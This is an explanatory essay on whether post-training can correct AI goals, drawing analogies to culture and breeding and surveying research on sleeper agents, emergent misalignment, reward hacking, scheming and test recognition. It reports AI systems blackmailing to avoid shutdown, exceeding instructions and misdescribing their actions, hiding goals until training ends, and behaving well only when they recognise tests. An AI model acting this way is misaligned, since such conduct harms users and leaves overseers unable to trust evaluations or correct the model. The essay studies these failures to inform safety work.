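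Pope answers this with a story about a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other companies learn nothing from the explosions because they would never do the same. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose objective ignored human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz replies that the learner would only have to outdo the outer process at the relevant tasks, by any margin. Pope's story is a good reason to discount the human example, but how much to discount it depends on whether his explanation is right, and researchers still disagree about why human culture took off.

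Supervision is the condition that matters most for post-training. Nothing in evolution corrects a child who learns something that will reduce its fitness, but parents and priests intervene in children's learning for their own reasons. Post-training lets developers intervene in an AI's learning too.

### Breeding as a closer comparison

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing AI training to dog breeding. A breeder, like a developer, chooses what to reward and in what surroundings. Natural selection produced wolves, and people then bred from the animals that suited them until most dogs could live safely in a family home. Like culture, breeding acted on the results of an earlier process, but it changed the inherited drives themselves, which a tax or a taboo does not. If post-training resembles breeding, its prospects are better than the record of birth policies suggests.

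In some ways, developers are better placed than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and can only accept or reject a whole animal. Developers use gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) slightly to reduce its errors. They can also keep their standard fixed, while the traits that natural selection favoured kept changing, as *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* points out. And a language model has already learned what people mean by honesty from the text it was trained on, so post-training can connect its behaviour to a concept it has, whereas wolves had no concept of what their owners wanted.

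A biologist can understand fitness and still decide against having children, so understanding a goal is not enough to make someone pursue it. Breeders also judge dogs in homes and fields where people are in charge. A dog much cleverer than its owner might love human company and still decide to replace its owner with someone more attentive. Breeding is good evidence that people can select for friendly behaviour, but weak evidence about how a friendly animal would use power over them.

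### What developers can do that a culture can't

A culture can change people's desires only through what they see, hear and do, whereas developers can change a model's weights directly. This should make post-training much stronger than a sermon or a baby bonus. But gradient descent changes whichever weights improve the model's behaviour on the training examples. This might weaken an unwanted goal, or leave it in place and add an exception for situations like the examples. If the model behaves well on all the examples either way, developers can't tell from its training scores which has happened.

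Another advantage for developers is that they choose the rewards. Hungary could offer couples a loan for having children, but it couldn't decide how much they would enjoy having them. The advantage depends on rewarding the right thing. British drinks companies responded to a sugar tax by cutting sugar to just below the taxed level, and a model rewarded when people like its answers may similarly learn to flatter them.

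Developers have an even clearer advantage in testing. Hungary will not know until the 2030s how its policies affected completed family size. A developer can test copies of a model in thousands of invented situations in a day, and can compare two versions that differ in a single respect. These tests are less useful if the model can distinguish them from real use, or if situations arise in real use that nobody thought to test.

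If a correction fails, developers can go back to a saved copy of the model and try something else, but Romania could not return to 1966. A correction also doesn't need constant upkeep if the weights stay fixed after training, whereas Fijian women have to teach each generation which fish to avoid. Developers would lose this advantage if models kept learning during use, and they would have to repeat the correction for any new model they trained from scratch.

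Resistance is harder to compare. Romanian women wanted small families and found ways around the law. A model with no goals about its own training can't resist in this way. A more capable model might have a goal, understand that developers would remove that goal if they noticed it, and behave well until training ended. So post-training has large advantages over culture as long as developers can recognise bad behaviour and try again, but these advantages may shrink as models become more capable.

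### Culture on both sides

On the last day of 2003, long before post-training of language models existed, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared people's loyalty to their genes with an AI's loyalty to its makers. Dai thought people had kept having children because of inherited desire and because of childhood teachings that justified having a family, such as belief in a God who wants people to multiply. Birth control made the desire easy to satisfy without having a child. Since the invention of the printing press, Dai argued, competing ideas, or memes, had spread too fast for genes or these older beliefs to keep up.

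In this account, culture therefore both corrects human drives and causes that correction to fail. This fits the decline of the Church's influence in France and the effect of Brazilian television's childless heroines. Dai feared that a very intelligent AI would easily get around any desires its makers built in, and would find their arguments that it should serve humans as unconvincing as many people now find the command to fill the earth.

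Dai also saw a reason for hope: an AI might not need memes, so its makers could build only one, or prevent several from discussing philosophy. Language models have made this much less realistic, because they learn from an enormous collection of human ideas and can exchange text with one another. In 2025 Karpathy said that they still had no culture of their own. He said that no model was writing books for other models to learn from, and he thought that models were still too much like children to create a culture.

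In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight rates out of ten how well people still pursue each of the things that used to lead to reproduction. A ten means people pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Safety | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
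| Raising children | 7 |

The average is 8.2, although Dynomight admits the numbers are made up. The list is also biased toward success, because it includes only goals that psychologists already find in people. Dynomight's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact scores. People still care about these goals, but pursuing them no longer leads to fitness. For example, one Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 children, but hardly any man wants to do the same.

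Post-training could fail in the same way. Developers might reward a model for being polite, citing sources and finishing tasks, and get a model that reliably does all three while misleading its users. Stronger rewards wouldn't help, because the problem would be the choice of which behaviors to reward.

Dynomight thinks births would be lower still if parents didn't raise their children to value having a family, and sees no obvious equivalent that would keep a new AI acting as intended. Post-training could be one, but only if developers kept repeating it, as parents and churches repeat their teachings. If AIs developed a culture of their own, Dynomight expects it to reward copying. A message urging AIs to copy themselves to more servers would outlast one about serving humans. This danger is smaller while developers decide which models to copy, because they copy the ones they and their customers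 prefer. It would grow if AIs could copy themselves or choose what their successors learn.

### Slow checks on fast learners

The essayist Gwern Branwen describes such arrangements more generally in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Many systems contain a fast process that learns from convenient signals, inside a slow one that depends on real outcomes. A company that could learn only from going bankrupt would get a single yes or no about millions of decisions. Companies therefore track quicker measures, such as daily users. These can be misleading, but a company that follows misleading measures for long enough will run out of money.

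Branwen's AI example is from DeepMind, where researchers trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within each game, the agents learned from rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Between games, the system replaced agents that lost too often with altered copies of better ones. The changes included how much reward the agent got for each event. An agent could learn quickly from these rewards, but if it collected them and kept losing, its reward values would die out.

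For humans, the slow process is natural selection, and both drives and culture are part of the fast one. On this view, we shouldn't expect culture to bring people back to fitness, because convenient signals, such as who seems successful, shape culture too. Correction comes instead from the growth of groups like the Amish, which takes centuries. Branwen doubts that selection has ever done much to improve cultures. Cultures rarely die out, each contains thousands of practices that survive or disappear together, and those practices change faster than selection can sort them. Robin Hanson, by contrast, thinks selection among cultures worked well until recently. Mowshowitz leans the same way, noting that celibate religious orders used to limit their own size and that selection controlled culture better when culture changed slowly.

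A simple formula, offered as an illustration, shows why speed matters. Suppose that behaviour drifts away from the target by *d* each year, and that every *T* years the slow process removes a fraction *k* of the gap. The gap just before each check then settles at

gap = *d* × *T* / *k*.

If *d* is 1 and selection removes a tenth of the gap every 25 years, the gap settles at 250. If developers check a model every three months and remove half of the gap each time, the model's gap settles at 0.5 for the same *d*. But if the model drifted 500 times as fast as the culture, its gap would also settle at 250.

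Post-training is part of the fast process, since it relies on measures that developers can collect quickly. The slow process happens as people use the model. Customers leave, accidents occur or regulators intervene, and developers retrain or withdraw the model. This works only if people notice the failures and survive them. Bankruptcy removes bad companies without saving them, and a similar check on AI would come too late if a single failure did irreparable harm. Profit is also an imperfect target, because people will pay for a product that is bad for them.

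A check also has to be hard to switch off. Branwen describes researchers who made gloves and socks to warn people who could no longer feel pain, for example because of leprosy. Patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it on again. Branwen argues that pain protects people because they can't dismiss it so easily. An AI that could disable its own monitoring would be in the same position as those patients.

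### Predictions that experiments could test

If post-training works like a tax or a weight-loss drug, the original goal should survive it. Researchers could test this by teaching one model an unwanted goal and then training that goal away, while a second model never learns it. They would then give both models the same few examples of the unwanted behaviour. If the corrected model learned the behaviour much faster, the old goal had probably survived in some form. If both learned at the same speed, post-training would be more like breeding.

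The birth-rate record also suggests that blocking a behaviour leads to evasion. Researchers could test for this in AI by taking a CoinRun agent that has learned to run right and penalizing it for touching the wall at the end of a level. If the agent stopped just short of the wall and still ignored the coin, it would be acting like the drinks companies. If it went for the coin instead, the penalty would have corrected more than touching the wall.

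Another experiment could help decide what post-training corresponds to in humans. Researchers would train several models on the same material but vary when they see the examples of good behaviour, mixing them into pretraining for some models and saving them until the end for others. If pretraining builds something like inherited drives, models that see the examples late should abandon good behaviour more often in unfamiliar situations than models that see them early. If all training is like learning within one lifetime, late examples should work about as well as early ones.

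Pope proposes a test of whether safety methods survive technical progress. He lists eight methods for aligning models and eleven recent advances in building them, and suggests picking from the 88 possible pairs at random to see whether the advance weakens the method. He expects some interference, but nothing that ordinary engineering can't fix. Mowshowitz would not find that very reassuring, because he expects the methods to fail at much higher levels of ability. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on a series of increasingly capable models. If the methods worked equally well throughout the series, that would count against the fear that intelligence helps a model get around them. A steady decline would count against Pope's view.

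Dynomight's worry about AI culture should be tested experimentally. Researchers could let models in a closed system leave notes for their successors and train each new generation partly on the notes that earlier models had copied most. They would use post-training to correct the models in one group only once, before the experiment began, and would repeat the correction in each generation of a second group. If Dynomight is right, notes that encourage copying will spread in both groups, and good behaviour will decline faster in the group corrected only once. If good behaviour lasted equally well in both, models would be better than people at passing on what their makers taught them.

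## Does later training repair AI goals that came out wrong?

Researchers can give a language model an unwanted tendency, try to train it away and see what remains. In one of the first well-known experiments of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and then to do something harmful. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and even adversarial training, which is meant to expose and remove unsafe behaviour. In some cases adversarial training made a model better at recognising its cue, so it looked safe in tests but was still dangerous.

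Hubinger and colleagues had planted this behaviour on purpose, however, and made it appear only after a cue. Training corrects what a model does during training, so it can easily miss a behaviour that never appears there. The experiment shows that safety training can leave a harmful tendency in place, but not how often it does. A tendency that arises by accident might be easier to remove, because nobody has designed it to stay hidden.

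### A fault that 120 examples could fix

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered such an accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers, adapted from Hubinger's data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers use "misalignment" for harmful behaviour that developers didn't intend, and "emergent misalignment" for its spread from such narrow training.

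*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

To find out why, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates this activity into about two million features. They found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful one normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice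 strengthens the malicious characters likely to give it, so the model also takes on their other behaviour.

Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found many stories about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning brings out something the model already had rather than creating a new goal.

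The fault was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and about 120 examples cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous reply. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 percent, even though insecure code had caused the problem. So few examples may have been enough because the model still had its helpful character.

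The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds stayed above their original level. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but left more of the habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues say that light fine-tuning can fix this type of misalignment, but don't claim that it can fix others.

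These tests also grade answers to questions. A model that writes that it wants to rule the world may be playing a villain, which is different from competently pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

### The right cue can bring it back

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its earlier training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as Python code. They also tested models trained on the good and bad examples mixed together.

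| GPT-4o's training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good conversation | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good conversation | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Close to 0 | 0.41% |

Training on good conversations afterwards nearly solved the problem. About one answer in 240 (0.41 percent) was still misaligned, whereas GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before any of this training. Mixing good examples with the bad ones mostly hid the problem. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned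 when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The order probably matters because a model that sees good and bad examples together can learn both behaviours and when to use each. Once the bad examples stop, nothing in the training maintains the bad behaviour. Unfortunately, mixed data is more realistic, because developers train on huge collections in which a few bad examples can go unnoticed. Dubiński and colleagues found an effect when only 5 percent of the examples were insecure code.

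In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar pattern in more realistic training. They studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the work, in this case by cheating on programming tasks. The cheating led to broader misalignment. Ordinary safety training improved the models' behaviour in chat more than in agent tasks, where a model acts on its own with tools. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as another case in which misalignment survived safety training in some contexts.

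MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed on this task, so a model that cheats is following instructions and is less likely to take on a dishonest character. This greatly reduced the wider misalignment, and Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a cue for misaligned behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so. When they later repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6 percent of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written its own training answers, as models do in reinforcement learning.

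### Blocking the feature

If a few features control the misbehaviour, developers could try to suppress them directly. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a penalty on such features while a model trains on harmful examples. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with continued training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses this result and another penalty, which failed because the model came to represent the same trait differently. Its method completely removes the relevant part of the model's activity instead of penalizing it, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass.

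The penalties failed for much the same reason that Romania's abortion ban lost much of its effect. The harmful examples kept rewarding bad answers, so the model learned another way to produce them. But developers can remove the harmful examples once they find them, whereas Ceauşescu could not remove people's reasons for wanting small families. A penalty is most useful when developers don't know which examples are causing the trouble, but they still need to know which features to penalize.

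### Why reasons worked better than examples

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training was chat, but the scenario gave the model tools to use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) suggests that the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

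The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios like the tests and trained the model on the transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then trained it on new transcripts in which it also discussed its values and explained its choice. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

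| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these cases, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases and took one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model never had to act for itself in those conversations. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass these tests. By contrast, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved much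 more often than its successors, which had not trained on such cases, in situations far from its training.

It is less clear that the reasons made the difference. Before using the advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, misaligned behaviour stayed at 19 percent, so discussing ethics alone had almost no effect. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, the judgement behind them, or both.

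Still, explanations would plausibly help most in new situations. Fijian women avoid toxic fish without knowing about the toxin, which works because the taboo only has to cover a short list of fish. But nobody could list every situation an AI agent will meet. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong may also refuse to forge a document, while one that has learned only to ignore compromising emails may not.

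Kutasov and colleagues also taught the model the constitution through stories about AIs behaving well and documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was a fairly easy test. A long period of training that rewarded the model only for finishing tasks would be a harder one. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

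Success on one problem also doesn't mean that such training usually carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that most of the methods they tried for changing behaviour were much weaker than the best one. They needed many attempts to find that method, and a test that showed which attempts had worked.

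AI may reduce the work these attempts require. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the research literature, proposed methods and trained other models by itself. It worked on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and for each it found a fix that improved the scores without making the model less capable. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Claude was also aiming at particular benchmarks, so some of its fixes may have improved the scores without correcting the underlying failure.

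### When a model knows it is being tested

All these results depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in real use. According to a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests of misalignment, partly because it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's training on cases like the tests may have contributed to this improvement, since a model that has seen thousands of staged dilemmas should recognise the next one more easily.

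A simple formula, offered as an illustration, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, and that otherwise it misbehaves at a rate *r*. Then

measured misbehaviour = (1 − *a*) × *r*.

If a model that recognises no tests misbehaves in 20 percent of them, and later training lowers this to 2 percent, the training may have reduced *r* to 2 percent. But the score would be the same if *r* were still 20 percent and the model now recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those. In real use, that model would misbehave ten times as often as one whose *r* had fallen to 2 percent. Training could also have had some of both effects, and a model that recognises a test might have behaved well anyway.

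In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research studied training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Less scheming in tests could mean that the training had worked or that the models had noticed they were being tested. Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, but models don't always write down what they notice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. When the researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

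Such tools are becoming more important because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. But the translations could be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. If researchers can find the activity that goes with recognising a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model misbehaves more. If it does, the original test score overstated how well the model behaves.

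### Changing what a model reads first

Developers can change the text a model learns from in pretraining instead of correcting the model afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to ordinary text, about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AIs in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

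They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned but tempting, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the model rather than to its developers. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
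|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories about well-behaved AIs helped far more than removing human-written text about badly behaved ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios that the stories didn't cover. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs.

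Post-training did not erase the effect of what the models had read earlier. But this was not a fair test of post-training, because its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or offensive material, while the scenarios were about deception and power. Post-training aimed at deception might have removed much of the remaining effect. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well during a long task, which models this small can't do.

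Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the first model had learned to represent bad behaviour more clearly, which made the behaviour easier to target in post-training. If they are right, hiding every bad example from a model could make it harder to correct.

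The good documents also worked when they were added late. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were present throughout. This counts somewhat against the idea that early pretraining gives a model something like inherited drives that later training can't change. It also means developers can add the documents to an existing model, although average scores on tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

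Good pretraining did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned them on harmful examples. More specific preparation may help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that including suitable documents in the last part of pretraining reduced misalignment after later training on risky advice from 49 to 21 percent on questions like the training examples, and from 41 to 17 percent on other questions. The reduction is large, but the remaining misalignment is still too high for a company to want to release the model.

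Earlier safety training can also protect a model during reinforcement learning, because a model that never tries a harmful action can't earn a reward for it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two models without safety training learned to exploit a badly designed task in harmful ways, while most safety-trained models of the same size did so rarely or never. Safety training could have a different effect in other tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that it gave some protection in reinforcement learning, but it made no difference when they gave the models bad answers to copy, presumably because the models no longer had to come up with the bad behaviour themselves.

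### Rejecting a model instead of repairing it

Sometimes a developer decides that a model isn't good enough to release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

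Shelving a model that fails its tests is a form of selection, as when a breeder does not breed from an aggressive dog. It protects users from the rejected model without requiring anyone to understand or remove the fault. It also gives the company a strong reason to do better next time, since a shelved model earns nothing. But it can only favour models that pass the tests, and those models might be well behaved or just good at recognising tests.

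Repeated attempts make this problem worse. Suppose that a test catches a faulty model 80 percent of the time. A single faulty model then has a 20 percent chance of passing. If developers adjust the model after each failure without removing the fault, and its chances are the same each time, the probability that it passes at least one of five attempts is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%.

In practice the chance could be higher still, because developers adjust the model to do better on the test it has just failed. They can reduce this risk by keeping some tests that they never train on and rarely use. Kutasov and colleagues valued the blackmail scenario for this purpose because it was unlike anything in their training data. Once developers train on such a test, a good score is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.
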